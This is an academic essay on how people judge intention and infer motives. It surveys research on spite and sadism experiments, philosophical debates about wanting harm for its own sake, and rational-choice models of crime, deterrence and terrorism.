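Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, suggest why defaults might matter. They propose that people call a result intentional to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it, or wanted to avoid it. A chairman with ordinary concerns might have rejected the harmful programme, so this chairman's lack of concern made a difference. It made no difference to the helpful programme, which even a chairman who loved the environment would have approved. In their experiments, judgements of intention and causation closely tracked each other, and judgements of causation also showed a side-effect effect. The theory also covers Davidson's nervous climber. When a desire leads to its object by such a strange route,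 people are almost as reluctant to say that the desire caused the result as to say that the agent acted intentionally.

Norms affect many other judgements, and Kirfel and Phillips (2022) point out that researchers have often devised a separate explanation for each. A theory that covers both causation and intention therefore has an advantage. On this theory, the wage-earner at the pump counts as poisoning the family intentionally, because almost anyone else would have stopped.

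All these theories take people's answers at face value, and there is some reason not to. Knobe's participants could only say yes or no. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) found that people who could choose among several descriptions of a harmful side effect rarely chose "intentionally" and distinguished it from "knowingly", roughly as the Model Penal Code distinguishes purpose from knowledge. *Understanding side effect intentionality asymmetries* (Laurent and colleagues, 2021) found that people also interpret the question differently in the two versions. They take the question about help to be about whether helping was what the agent was intentionally doing, or why he acted, and the question about harm to be about whether he intentionally acted, knowing that harm would follow. Many of the people who say that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment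 may therefore mean only that he acted knowing it would be harmed.

Blame alone does not seem to explain the results. German managers were more likely than other people to call the harm intentional but did not blame the chairman more, and the minority who said it was unintentional still rated his blame at 3.7 out of 6. Professional training does not remove the effect. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde surveyed judges in 2017 and found that the judges, too, were more willing to call a side effect intentional when it was bad, and even more willing when it was worse.

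### How people infer a motive

Wrongdoers seldom announce their motives as the chairman does, so observers usually have to infer them. Observers who agree about the intention can still judge the act differently if they infer different motives. People think less badly of someone who injures another person in self-defence than of someone who does it for gain, and they often approve of a lie that spares a friend's feelings. But they do not always take account of what the wrongdoer was thinking. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) discusses when inferences about the wrongdoer's mind affect moral judgement and when they don't. It adds that the victim's state of mind also matters, for example whether the victim consented.

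Observers judge a wrongdoer's motives by who gained from the action, how much effort or money he spent on it, and how he reacted to the result. They also consider how quickly he decided. Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro found that people think worse of someone who quickly decides to do wrong than of someone who hesitates first, apparently because a quick decision suggests that he had no reservations. This inference can be wrong, since a frightened person may also decide quickly.

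People can condemn someone for a bad motive even when he has caused no harm. They condemn an investor who hopes for a natural disaster because he will profit from it, even though he can do nothing to bring it about. A bad motive can also make people think less of someone who does good. George Newman and Daylian Cain described a man who volunteers at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who works there. People thought worse of him than of a man who helped out in a coffee shop for the same reason, although only the volunteer at the shelter had helped the homeless.

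People can also judge a person differently from his act. In another experiment, a man discovers his girlfriend's affair and beats either her or her cat. People consider beating the girlfriend the worse act, but they think the man who beats the cat is the worse person. One explanation is that cruelty to animals is rarer and so seems to reveal more about him. Anyone trying to predict what a wrongdoer will do next has good reason to consider the person as well as the act, because the same motive can lead to many different actions. But it is hard to infer the motive from an act, since people can do the same thing for many different reasons.

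When the evidence is ambiguous, people rely on their general beliefs about motives and make some regular mistakes, such as overestimating self-interest. For example, when told that some blood donors were paid, people underestimate how many of those donors would have given blood without payment.

People also tend to overlook circumstances when they judge motives. More than 7,000 participants in Many Labs 2 read an essay about the death penalty and learned that its author had not chosen which side to argue. They still thought the author probably held the view the essay argued for. On a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (for it), they rated the author's own view at about 11 when the essay was in favour and about 4.5 when it was against. An observer who reasons this way about a conscript or an employee following instructions will attribute the organisation's aims to the individual.

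People also attribute different motives to their own side and to their enemies. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) asked Israelis and Palestinians why each group took part in their conflict. Both tended to explain their own side's aggression by love of their own people, and the other side's by hatred. American Democrats and Republicans showed the same bias, but it shrank when the researchers paid them for accurate answers about the other party, so at least some of them could evidently judge more accurately when they had a reason to.

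### Victims, perpetrators and the myth of pure evil

Observers also differ for reasons other than group loyalty. For *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Interpersonal Conflict* (1990), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and two colleagues asked people for two true stories, one about a time someone had made them angry and one about a time they had made someone else angry. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the differences between the two kinds could not be due to victims and perpetrators being different sorts of people.

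As victims, people tended to describe what the other person did as arbitrary, gratuitous or impossible to understand. They often presented it as part of a long series of provocations and said the damage had lasted. As perpetrators, they gave reasons that made sense of what they had done. They described a single incident that was over, and were more likely to mention circumstances that excused them and to think the victim had overreacted.

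The two stories may have differed only because people chose different incidents for them. To test this, Baumeister and Arlene Stillwell later gave everyone the same story, about a student who breaks a promise to help another with coursework, and asked them to retell it in the first person as either the victim or the wrongdoer. Both groups distorted the facts to about the same extent, but in opposite directions. The victim's version is therefore not necessarily accurate, even if it deserves more sympathy.

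In *Evil* (1997), Baumeister argues that a similar gap exists for serious violence. The victim usually loses much more than the perpetrator gains, so an act that seems minor or necessary to the perpetrator is a catastrophe to the victim. He thinks people account for this gap with what he calls the myth of pure evil. In the myth, evildoers harm wholly innocent people deliberately and mainly for pleasure. They are outsiders who have always been this way, and they want to destroy order and peace. Baumeister grants that a few people enjoy cruelty, but he thinks most perpetrators want something else and many believe they are in the right.

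Hartman and colleagues (2022) suggest that people judge moral character by how good or bad someone is and how much power that person has to act on it. The three extremes are the hero, the villain and the victim, and the villain resembles the evildoer in Baumeister's myth of pure evil. Opportunists and people who try to be good but fail are between these extremes, where Baumeister would put most real offenders.

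Baumeister's experiments concern everyday quarrels, and he relies on looser evidence from history, crime and interviews to extend his conclusions to torture and massacre. Rejecting the victim's version in favour of the perpetrator's would also be a mistake, because a man who says he had no choice has an obvious interest in being believed. Listeners seem to take such motives into account. According to *Goal inference in moral narratives* (2024), audiences try to work out what a storyteller wants them to think, and may doubt the story's accuracy if they suspect that he wants to look good.

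### From short stories to real adversaries

Most of this evidence comes from stories a few sentences long, which differ from real cases in important ways. The stories often state what the agent wants, so the experiments show how people use a known motive, not whether they can discover one. Participants can't question the imaginary chairman or wait to see what he does next, and they lose nothing by being wrong. A random sample of Germans makes it safer to generalise about who would give a certain answer, but it doesn't show that people judge real cases the same way.

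When asked what the chairman wants, many readers also say he has a moderate desire to harm the environment, even though he has said only that he doesn't care. They may reason that nobody could be so casual about the damage without liking it somewhat. That inference is sometimes fair when applied to real people, but making it means treating indifference as an aim, and anyone assessing an adversary could do the same.

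Suppose an intruder wrecks part of an archive while forcing his way to a safe. The security manager will probably say that he destroyed the records intentionally, which is a normal use of the word. But it would be a mistake to conclude that he came to destroy them and will return for the copies. The tests that distinguished the two bombers are more useful here than the word "intentionally". A saboteur will look for backups in another building, but a thief who doesn't care about the records will not.

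Anger can also affect the calculation earlier, through the manager's starting estimate of how common saboteurs are. With λ at 1, the manager's estimate of the probability of sabotage rose from 10% to 69% when the intruder walked past the cash box. If outrage at an earlier break-in had raised the starting estimate to 30%, it would have risen to about 90% after the same observation.

People also tend to overestimate how much self-interest motivates others, which has the opposite effect. A manager who assumes that everyone is after money may offer a reward for the return of stolen records and be baffled when the thief burns them.

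## Whether anyone wants harm for its own sake

A thief who burns stolen records when he could have returned them for a reward has given up money to do damage. He may be destroying evidence, or he may bear the company a grudge. Under Dennett's rules, the manager would try explanations like these before deciding that the thief simply wanted the damage. Many philosophers argue that nobody does anything intentionally without seeing something good in it, which seems to leave little room for people who want harm for its own sake. Economists and psychologists have offered people in laboratory experiments the chance to do harm that earns them nothing, and counted how many take it.

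### The guise of the good

The guise of the good is the thesis that people see some good in whatever they do intentionally. Tenenbaum's *Guise of the Good* (2013) traces it to Plato's early dialogues. An action can seem good to someone in this sense because it is exciting, useful or funny, even if it does not seem morally good. A psychopath with no interest in morality is therefore not a counterexample, as long as he sees some point in what he does.

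Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, defends the thesis with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who acts intentionally takes some feature of the action to be a reason for doing it.
2. A reason for doing something makes it worth doing, at least in one respect.
3. Whatever makes an action worth doing in some respect makes it good in that respect.
4. So people who act intentionally believe that what they are doing is good in some respect.

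Raz allows for borderline cases of intentional action. The murderer Perry Smith told Truman Capote that he thought his victim a very nice gentleman right up to the moment he cut the man's throat, and that he didn't realise what he had done until he heard the sound. Raz suggests that Smith had so little control over what he was doing that his act was barely intentional.

Anscombe supported the thesis with the example of a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. He doesn't want it for anything, and he can't say what is attractive about it. She thought we would not understand him. Opponents reply that the wish is odd but coherent.

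The guise of the good does not rule out malice, even in the narrow sense. The man who pumps poison out of hatred may think the family deserve to die, or look forward to the satisfaction of killing them, and he would see either as a good. A critic could object that if he is after the satisfaction, he wants the deaths only as a means to it. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, answered a similar argument about selfishness by pointing out that people usually get satisfaction from a thing because they already wanted it. If the man had not wanted the family dead, their deaths would not have pleased him. The thesis excludes only someone who wants the deaths but sees nothing good in them, or who wants them simply because they are bad.

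### Satan and the pear tree

In *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's Satan gives up hope of returning to heaven and declares "Evil, be thou my Good". Anscombe thought this could make sense, because Satan could explain what he sees as good about evil. He could say that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free.

David Velleman objected in 1992 that this defence makes Anscombe's Satan "a rather sappy Satan". This Satan rejects goodness only because he has found something wrong with it, so he is still pursuing what he thinks worthwhile. A properly satanic Satan would want what he correctly judged to be worthless. Velleman thinks this is possible because desiring something means treating it as a thing to be brought about, which is different from judging it good. But Milton also gives Satan pride, envy and a wish for revenge, so the poem is not clear evidence for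 Velleman's version of him.

When Augustine was sixteen, he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree one night. He had better pears at home, and the boys threw most of what they took to the pigs. He wrote in his *Confessions* that he had "no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself". But this explanation did not satisfy him, and he also thought that he would never have done it alone and that he may have been enjoying a sham kind of freedom by breaking a rule and getting away with it. A boy can see both company and a feeling of freedom as good.

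Michael Stocker (1979) argues that ordinary moods provide many counterexamples to the guise of the good. People who feel jealous, humiliated or abandoned often want to hurt someone, and not always the person who hurt them. A rejected lover may decide that if he can't have a woman, nobody will. Stocker holds that people in such moods are attracted to the harm itself, without thinking it would do any good. He also describes depressed people who still see the good in things but no longer want them. Their depression is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that people want whatever they judge good, which many defenders of the guise of the good do not make.

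Tenenbaum answers cases like the jealous lover's by separating how things appear from what a person believes. In his view, to want something is for it to appear good, whether or not the person believes it is. He compares this to an optical illusion in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a squash player who has just lost may feel an urge to hit his opponent with his racket, although he doesn't believe there would be any value in it.

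Critics suspect that this makes the thesis trivial. If "appears good" means only "attracts", then everyone who wants something finds that it appears good. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people aim at many other things. Tenenbaum defends a position between the two, on which action aims at the good much as belief aims at the truth. On his view, this explains why we can criticise people for acting on bad reasons, just as we can for believing things on poor evidence. That gives the thesis some content, but it barely changes Stocker's description of the jealous lover. The harm attracts him, and the dispute is about whether to call that attraction an appearance of goodness.

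### Acting for no good reason

Kieran Setiya has a more general objection that does not need unusual characters. Suppose a man cuts down his neighbour's hedge because the neighbour's dog barked at him a year ago. It can be true both that he did it because of the barking and that the barking gave him no reason to do it. Setiya argues that since both can be true, the man could believe both about himself. He would then be acting intentionally, and could answer "Why?", while seeing nothing good in what he was doing.

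Tenenbaum points out that two things can both be true even when nobody could believe both of himself. It may be raining while I don't believe that it is, but I can't sensibly think "It is raining and I don't believe it". This shows a gap in Setiya's argument, but it doesn't show that the man with the hedge couldn't sensibly think both things about himself, since "I know it's no reason, but that's why I'm doing it" sounds more like an embarrassing admission than a contradiction.

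Raz distinguishes two ways in which badness might explain an action. Someone might act *for the reason* that an act is bad, taking its badness to count in its favour. Or someone might be *moved* by its badness, so that the features that make the act bad lead him to do it. A person can be moved in this way without knowing it. A manager who humiliates a junior colleague in a meeting may sincerely believe that she is correcting an error, when in fact his discomfort motivates her. Raz calls such a belief a masking belief because it hides the agent's real motive from her.

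Raz accepts that bad features can move people to act, but doubts that anyone can treat badness as a reason. People who say they did something because it was bad usually turn out to have enjoyed hurting someone, or to have wanted to shock, and they saw some good in that. The difficult case is a person he calls the Luciferian, who knows that badness cannot be a reason and tries to make it one precisely because it cannot be, like someone determined to add one to one without getting two. Raz leaves open whether the Luciferian comes to believe that he has succeeded, in which case the guise of the good needs a small exception, or only deceives himself, in which case it needs none.

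Immanuel Kant also denied that human beings act from opposition to morality as such. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he describes a diabolical will as one for which resistance to the moral law is itself an incentive, and says that no human being has one. In his view, wicked people still recognise the law but put self-love ahead of it. The same book calls envy, ingratitude and joy in other people's misfortunes diabolical vices. The man who hates the family could have all of these vices without having a diabolical will, because he wants the family dead and has no interest in breaking the moral law for its own sake. But "self-love" is a strange name for his motive if he is prepared to ruin himself to see them die.

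### The price of harm

Philip Pettit explained the Knobe effect by saying that doing good requires more than doing evil. A woman who visits a friend in hospital only because it is on her way home has not shown much friendship, but a mugger who would have stayed at home if it had rained has still robbed and injured someone. Pettit also thinks that people who do evil seldom pursue it regardless of the consequences for themselves, and that they usually harm others because it is convenient and stop when it isn't.

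How much people will give up to do harm is something an experiment can measure. The simplest model gives the agent a utility of

U = x − s × y

where x is the agent's own payoff, y is the other person's, and s measures spite. An agent with an s of 0 is indifferent to the other person, and one with a negative s is kind. Suppose both people have 10, and the agent can spend 1 to destroy 4 of what the other has. His utility is 10 − 10s if he does nothing and 9 − 6s if he destroys. Destroying is better for him when 4s is greater than 1, so he does it if s is above 1/4. In general, if each unit he spends destroys k units, he destroys when s is above 1/k.

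According to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, biologists use "spite" more strictly, for behaviour that lowers the lifetime fitness of both the one who harms and the one harmed, and evolved examples are extraordinarily rare. A person who gives up a few pounds to annoy a stranger is spiteful only in the psychological sense.

Zizzo and Oswald ran the first well-known test, reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). At Warwick University, 116 people, mostly students, took part in groups of four. They earned money by betting, but two people in each group received larger stakes and a further gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could see who had received what. The lucky pair ended up with about £11 each on average and the others with about £6. Each person could then anonymously destroy, or "burn",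 the others' money by paying between 2 and 25 pence for every pound destroyed.

Zizzo and Oswald found that 62.5% of the participants burned something, and that the average person lost almost half of what he or she had. They had expected the highest price, the one-for-four case in the model, to nearly end burning. People destroyed less at that price, but just as many of them chose to destroy. Those who paid it in the Warwick sessions gave up nearly 15% of their own earnings on average. Confusion does not seem to explain the burning, because well over half still burned after the experimenters had explained aloud that they could gain nothing by it. One flaw in the design is that the experimenters raised negative balances to zero, so burning may have seemed free to people who expected to lose everything. Zizzo and Oswald looked for signs of this and found none.

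These results do not fit the model well. If s alone explained the burning, fewer people should burn as the price rises, unless hardly anyone has an s between 0.02 and 0.25. People seem to have cared about whether the others deserved their money. Those who had received no gift burned the unearned gifts almost pound for pound, far more heavily than winnings from bets. Those who had received gifts did not behave this way, and some expected an attack. One explained that he knew the others were going to fry him, "So I fried them first". Much of the burning was therefore an attempt to correct an unfairness or repay an expected injury, and people who burn for those reasons can easily see some good in it.

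### Destruction without inequality

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove these motives. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by rating magazine advertisements. They worked in fixed, anonymous pairs, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's income. Both partners could expect to earn the same, and neither gained anything by destroying. In the open version, the partner could see exactly what had happened. In the hidden version, a random loss also reduced the partner's income, so the partner usually couldn't tell what had caused the loss.

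Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. In the hidden version, neither low earnings nor heavy losses made them destroy more, which counts against envy and revenge as motives. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear rather than kindness had restrained people in the open version, and that some people take pleasure in being nasty.

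Destroying was free in this experiment, however. In the model, any s above zero is enough to make someone destroy when harm costs nothing, so the results show that many people have a little spite, not that they would pay to act on it. The model also predicts that when harm is free, people will do either none or as much as they can. Roughly this happened in the auctions in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012), where a losing bidder could push up the winner's price at no cost or risk to himself. Nearly 70% of such bidders' choices were at one extreme or the other. Five people did the greatest possible harm at every opportunity, and six never did any.

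In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) let people pay to destroy another player's money, and had them play only once so that nobody could retaliate later. Each unit spent destroyed five of the other player's, so a player needed an s above 0.2 to find it worthwhile. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026), reports that 10% of players destroyed money in the open version and 25.8% in the hidden one, where chance might have destroyed the other player's money anyway. The simple model predicts less destruction in the hidden version. If there is, say, a one-in-three chance that the money will disappear regardless, paying to destroy it is partly a waste, and the s required rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Yet more than twice as many people paid. Players evidently dislike being seen as nasty, or seeing themselves that way, and the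 formula leaves this out.

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' income in about 30% of the cases where they could. The figure was 60% in games that allow feuds and 14% in games about cooperation and punishment. The paper found no sign that journals had favoured studies with high rates. In the games most like those of Zizzo and Abbink, people destroyed less often when it cost them something. The 30% average includes destruction driven by envy, retaliation and protest against unfair treatment, so it does not estimate how many people want harm for its own sake.

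### Fear of the other player

Most of these games let both players destroy at the same moment, which matters a great deal to real players. Jeon and Mago report that 56.3% of those who destroyed in Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version expected the other player to do the same, as did 85.7% in the open version. In the simple model this shouldn't matter, because an attack by the other player lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount whether or not he destroys, so it doesn't change whether destroying is worth the price.

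*An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* uses a model that allows for this. Roughly, a player destroys if

S + R × α > c

where S is the satisfaction he gets from destroying, R is his wish to pay back an attack, α is the probability he gives to being attacked, and c is the cost. Take a player with an S of 0.5, an R of 2 and a cost of 1. He leaves a partner he trusts alone, but destroys if he thinks the chance of an attack is more than one in four. Two such players who suspect each other will both destroy, although neither would have attacked a partner who could do nothing to him.

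To measure S alone, an experimenter can make the other player powerless, so that α is zero. Jeon and Mago describe several attempts:

- Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan let players pay to put a partner out of action. When both could do it, the rate of destruction reached 77.8%. When only one could, nobody did.
- In a similar game by Dora Simunovic and colleagues, about half attacked when both sides could, and 4% when only one could.
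- Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of players used a one-sided power to destroy.
- Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 11% of Americans did so in an online game, where it cost them nothing.

In the first two games, an attack also protected the attacker, so the high attack rates with two armed players partly reflect self-defence. The low rates with one armed player are more informative, because those attacks brought neither safety nor money. They suggest that Pettit is right about most people. Up to about one person in seven will harm a stranger who poses no threat, with nothing to gain, and hardly anyone did so in the games where attackers clearly had to pay.

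Even this remainder may not be pure spite. When Müller and colleagues gave players something else to do alongside the game, destruction fell considerably, so boredom may have caused some of it. In Namibia, 16% of the herders who destroyed another's income had also been unusually generous in a game about contributing to a common fund. Some people may like to have an effect on others, good or bad. Among herders who did not expect an attack, 22% destroyed another's income in areas with poor grazing and 7% did in better areas, which suggests that s varies with circumstances and is not a fixed trait.

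Augustine's remark that he would never have stolen the pears alone has some experimental support. Bauer et al., in *Nastiness in Groups*, gave more than 10,000 people the chance to pay to destroy someone else's income. Jeon and Mago put the rate of destruction at roughly 4% for people deciding alone and 13% for people deciding in groups, where each could feel less responsible. The rate fell when group members had to discuss and justify their choice.

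### Bugs and bursts of noise

Games in which players destroy a stranger's money by filling in a form are poor tests of sadism, the enjoyment of another's suffering, because the players never see the stranger's face. Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013) designed two experiments to detect sadism.

In one experiment, researchers asked 71 people to choose between four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill bugs, cleaning toilets, and enduring pain from ice-cold water. Those who chose to kill had to drop live bugs into a grinder and force down the lid, but a hidden barrier protected the bugs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, 26.8% chose to kill, 26.8% to help, 33.8% to clean toilets and 12.7% to endure the cold water. Those who chose to kill had the highest scores on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses,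 even after the researchers allowed for disgust, fear of bugs and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Among people with high scores, those who chose to kill reported more pleasure than those who chose another job.

A person may pick the bugs only to avoid the toilets, so the choice alone is weak evidence. The link with the questionnaire and the reported pleasure are better evidence, but they concern insects. The other experiment had a human victim. Participants played a computer game against an opponent who never attacked them, and whom they could punish with blasts of loud noise. Several unpleasant traits predicted who would do this when it was easy, but only sadism predicted it when participants first had to complete a boring task to earn the chance. This is a small exception to Pettit's generalisation, since these people spent their own time and effort to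 harm someone.

Other researchers have since found similar results. According to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, a later study used a bug grinder and blasts of noise, and found that a "dark" personality trait predicted how much people enjoyed them. In 2019, David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian reported eight studies with 2,255 participants in all. More sadistic people were more aggressive, even towards people who had not provoked them. They also enjoyed the aggression more, but only if they thought the victim had suffered, and afterwards they felt worse than before.

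### Telling the motives apart

The same act of destruction can come from different motives. The clearest way to distinguish them is to ask what would make the person stop wanting the harm.

| Motive | The person loses interest if | How well experiments isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | He can get the same benefit without the harm | Well, by making harm unprofitable |
| Envy | The other person is no longer better off | Fairly well, by paying both people the same |
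| Revenge | He learns that the victim never injured him | Partly, with strangers who meet once and a victim who cannot attack |
| Sadism | He learns that the victim feels nothing | Partly, by asking about pleasure and varying what the victim seems to feel |
| Spite | The other person is already as badly off as he can be | Poorly, as what remains when the other motives are gone |

The formula alone can only distinguish gain from the other motives. Someone who cares only about finishing ahead wants to maximise x − y, so his s is 1 and he will destroy in every game described here. His choices look the same as those of someone who wishes the other person harm. An envious person behaves as if s were positive when he is behind and zero when he is ahead, so an experimenter can detect him by changing who has more. It is harder to detect someone who treats a stranger as a stand-in for people who have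 wronged him elsewhere.

Revenge and spite are also easy to confuse when the victim has done something wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People who refuse a low offer appear to be punishing unfairness. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, found that some also paid to punish people who had been unfair to somebody else, and were generous in other games. Others refused low offers but did not punish on anyone else's behalf, and behaved selfishly in the other games. Yamagishi and colleagues call the second group's refusals spiteful, but they could equally be revenge, since each of these people had just received an insulting offer.

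Sadism is hard to classify under the narrow definition of malice. On Schopenhauer's view, the robber who tortures a policeman for amusement is the model of a malicious man. But if the robber wants only the thrill, and would be just as happy driving a fast car, the policeman's pain is a means to it, and he is malicious only in the broad sense. Butler's point applies to a man who enjoys his enemy's pain because he already wanted the enemy to suffer. It applies less clearly to a man who has nothing against his victim and has discovered that he likes hurting people. The experiments measure how much people enjoy harming others, but not whether the desire to harm comes before the enjoyment.

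The experiments also involve small sums and ordinary people. If one person in a thousand would give up everything he had to hurt strangers, an experiment with 116 participants would have an 89% chance of including no such person. Even if he took part, a game played for a few pounds couldn't show how much he would give up to hurt others.

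## How far criminals and terrorists act rationally

Players who burn a stranger's money in a laboratory risk a few pounds. A burglar risks prison and a suicide bomber gives up his life, so what they do is better evidence of how people pursue harmful ends when the stakes are high. Economists and planners often assume that such people are rational, but this can mean at least four things:

- They choose means suited to their ends.
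- Their preferences are consistent. Someone who would rather rob a bank than a shop, and a shop than a house, would rather rob a bank than a house.
- Their beliefs are accurate, or at least not wrong in a predictable direction.
- They pursue their own interests, such as money, comfort and survival.

A person can meet some of these standards and fail others. A thief who wrongly thinks that unlocked cash boxes are bait acts sensibly in walking past them, given what he believes. A man who plans a bombing for months and dies in it may meet the first three standards but not the fourth.

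In political argument, "rational" often has a different meaning. Elkus (2013), in *Do Some Men Want to Watch The World Burn?*, complains that people debating whether Iran's government is rational use the word to mean intelligent, civilised and cautious. Game theorists mean only that an agent's preferences are coherent enough for it to make choices. Such an agent can still take terrible risks. In Elkus's example, Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 because they expected to lose their empire if they didn't.

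### Reason and ends

People can choose suitable means whatever their ends are. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. In Hume's view, a man can discover by reasoning that a desire rests on a false belief or that his chosen means won't work, but he can't determine what to want by reasoning alone. If Hume is right, the man who pumps poison out of hatred may be making no mistake in his reasoning, however wicked he is.

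Immanuel Kant thought reason also limits which ends people may pursue, because it forbids treating others merely as means. The nephew would not accept a rule that let heirs kill him for his money, so his plan depends on an exception for himself that he can't justify. Christine Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view, argued in 1997 that Hume's followers can't even explain why people ought to take the means to their ends. If nothing makes an end worth pursuing, it is unclear why someone who neglects the means has made a mistake.

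On Kant's view, every murderer is irrational in one respect, but that doesn't help predict whether a particular murderer will choose a poison that works. The Humean sense of rationality is more useful for prediction, and a follower of Kant can use it too.

### Crime as a gamble

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that he first published in 1968, treats a crime as a gamble. A person offends if the expected utility of the offence is greater than that of spending the time in some other way. The expected utility of the offence is

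p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment expressed as a loss of money, and U turns amounts of money into utility. The gain can include satisfaction as well as goods, so the model also covers someone who attacks a person he hates.

Suppose a break-in would bring a burglar £500. He has a 5% chance of conviction, and the punishment would be as bad for him as losing £8,000. If his utility is the amount of money, the expected punishment is £400, so the break-in is worth £100 to him. He breaks in if the alternative is staying at home, which is worth nothing to him. To deter him, the state has to raise the expected punishment above £500, by raising either the chance of conviction above 6.25% or the punishment above £10,000, an increase of a quarter in either case. Heavy fines cost the state less than detectives do, so under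 this simple model, severe but rare punishments seem preferable.

The balance changes if the burglar likes or dislikes risk. Becker showed that raising the severity of punishment deters people more than raising its certainty if they dislike risk, and less if they enjoy it. Many people already believed that certainty deterred criminals more, and Becker pointed out that, in his model, this implies that criminals enjoy risk.

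The p in the formula has to be the burglar's own estimate of his chance of conviction, because he can't act on a chance he doesn't know about. If he thinks the chance is only 2%, then p is 2%, whatever the true chance is.

| What the burglar believes | Punishment | Expected punishment | Does he break in for £500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of conviction | £8,000 | £400 | Yes |
| 7% chance of conviction | £8,000 | £560 | No |
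| 5% chance of conviction | £12,000 | £600 | No |
| 2% chance of conviction | £8,000 | £160 | Yes |
| 2% chance of conviction | £12,000 | £240 | Yes |

In the last two rows he chooses sensibly by his own lights. Harsher sentences fail to stop him because his belief is false.

### What deters offenders

Reviews of the evidence generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Daniel Nagin concluded this in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found strong evidence that crime falls when there are more police, and weaker evidence that it falls when sentences get longer.

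The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because cities tend to hire more police when crime rises. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky avoided this problem by studying Buenos Aires after terrorists bombed its main Jewish centre in 1994. The government put guards outside Jewish institutions, so some streets gained police for reasons unrelated to car theft. Car thefts fell by about three-quarters on the guarded blocks relative to others, with little or no effect one or two blocks away. The thieves evidently noticed the guards, although some may have stolen cars elsewhere instead.

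Adult courts punish much more heavily than juvenile courts, so comparing people just under and just over 18 is a useful way to study the effect of harsher sentences. David Lee and McCrary found that in Florida, offending fell by only about 2% when young people turned 18. Very large increases in sentences can have more effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third, cut felony arrests in this group by 17 to 20%.

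Impatience could explain why longer sentences deter so little. Suppose an offender cares about each year 80% as much as the year before it. If the first year in prison counts as 1, a five-year sentence counts as about 3.4 and a ten-year sentence as about 4.5. Doubling the sentence makes it only a third worse to him. He has consistent preferences and chooses suitable means, and unlike in Becker's explanation, he needn't enjoy risk. Other people might still call his lack of concern for his future self irrational.

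Beliefs about punishment are often wrong. Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 people in 54 large American counties and found almost no connection between how certain and severe the interviewees thought punishment was and how certain and severe it actually was where they lived. Robert Apel reviewed such work in 2013 and concluded that people know roughly which penalties the law allows but are bad at estimating how likely or heavy they are in practice.

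Offenders learn from experience, though slowly. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran followed about 1,300 young people with serious convictions and found that those arrested for a crime raised their estimate of the risk of arrest by about 6% compared with those who got away with one. This looks like sensible updating, but it also means that someone who has avoided arrest several times may come to think the police never catch anyone. Seeing a police officer on the corner can correct that belief at once, but the offender may never hear about a change to the sentencing law.

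### Three tests for terrorists

In 2006 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed three tests of terrorists' rationality: whether they respond to incentives, whether they are narrowly self-interested, and whether their expectations are rational, meaning that their errors average out. He applied the tests separately to terrorist sympathisers, active terrorists and suicide attackers. *In the Opponent's Shoes* (Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, 2015) uses his scheme to examine the models that governments and researchers build to predict attacks. These models typically assume that attackers maximise expected utility, care only about particular consequences, such as deaths and economic damage, and judge probabilities without bias.

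There is fairly good evidence that terrorists respond to incentives. In 1973, American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied international attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell sharply after the change, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of diplomats elsewhere increased. Enders and Sandler called this substitution, because attackers replaced a method that had become harder with an easier one.

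Substitution does not show that attackers weigh their options carefully. Becker pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who spend at random will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises, because they can afford less of it. Similarly, attackers who picked at random from the methods open to them would hijack fewer planes once they couldn't get guns on board, and would use the other methods more.

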